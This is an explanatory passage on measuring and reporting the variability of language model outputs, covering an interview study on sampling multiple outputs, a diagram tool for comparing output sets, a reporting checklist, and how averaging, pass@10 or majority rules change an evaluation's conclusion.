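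People who work with language models already look at more than one output, but rarely at enough to measure rates precisely. For *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 researchers, ten of them doctoral students, who use language models for open-ended tasks. The participants considered single outputs misleading and judged prompts by several outputs, often five to ten. Before she could use an API, one participant had her husband and a graduate student run prompts by hand hundreds of times.

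People do not always have a common way to describe how much a set of texts varies. For example, a set of stories might have different plots but all be about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. The set would look varied if a researcher counted distinct plots but not if they counted distinct names, so they have to decide which differences matter before counting anything.

Reading every output also becomes tiring. Reif and colleagues built a tool that merges outputs into a diagram in which shared phrases form common paths and differences form branches. In three online studies with 40 to 47 participants each, the diagram helped people judge more accurately which of two sets of outputs was more varied, but they understood the details better from a plain list.

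### What to report

*Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a contribution to ICLR 2026, lists sampling, hardware, the test environment and the evaluation procedure as sources of variation. A report of a model's behaviour should give enough detail for someone else to repeat the measurement and see which of these might have changed. A report for the prime-number question could look like this.

| What to state | Example |
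|---|---|
| Prompt | The exact question, with no system prompt and a new conversation for each run |
| Model version | The full version name, the provider and the dates of the runs |
| Settings | Temperature 1, no truncation, a limit of 4,000 tokens |
| Reasoning effort | Medium |
| Number of samples | 20, with 14 "No", 5 "Yes" and 1 "Perhaps" |
| Rule for combining them | The share of runs that end in each answer, with no runs left out |

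If a provider hides a setting or doesn't let users change it, the report should say so. Raw counts are more useful than a percentage alone because readers can calculate their own intervals from them. If a person or another model sorted the responses into outcomes, the report should also include the sorting instructions. Garcia-Lorite and Merino treat this sorting as part of the measurement and recommend checking it separately.

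The rule for combining samples can change the conclusion. Mythos Preview succeeded in three of its ten attempts at the simulated attack, so the average gives a success rate of 30 per cent. Taking the best attempt, as pass@10 does, gives a success, while taking the most common outcome gives a failure.
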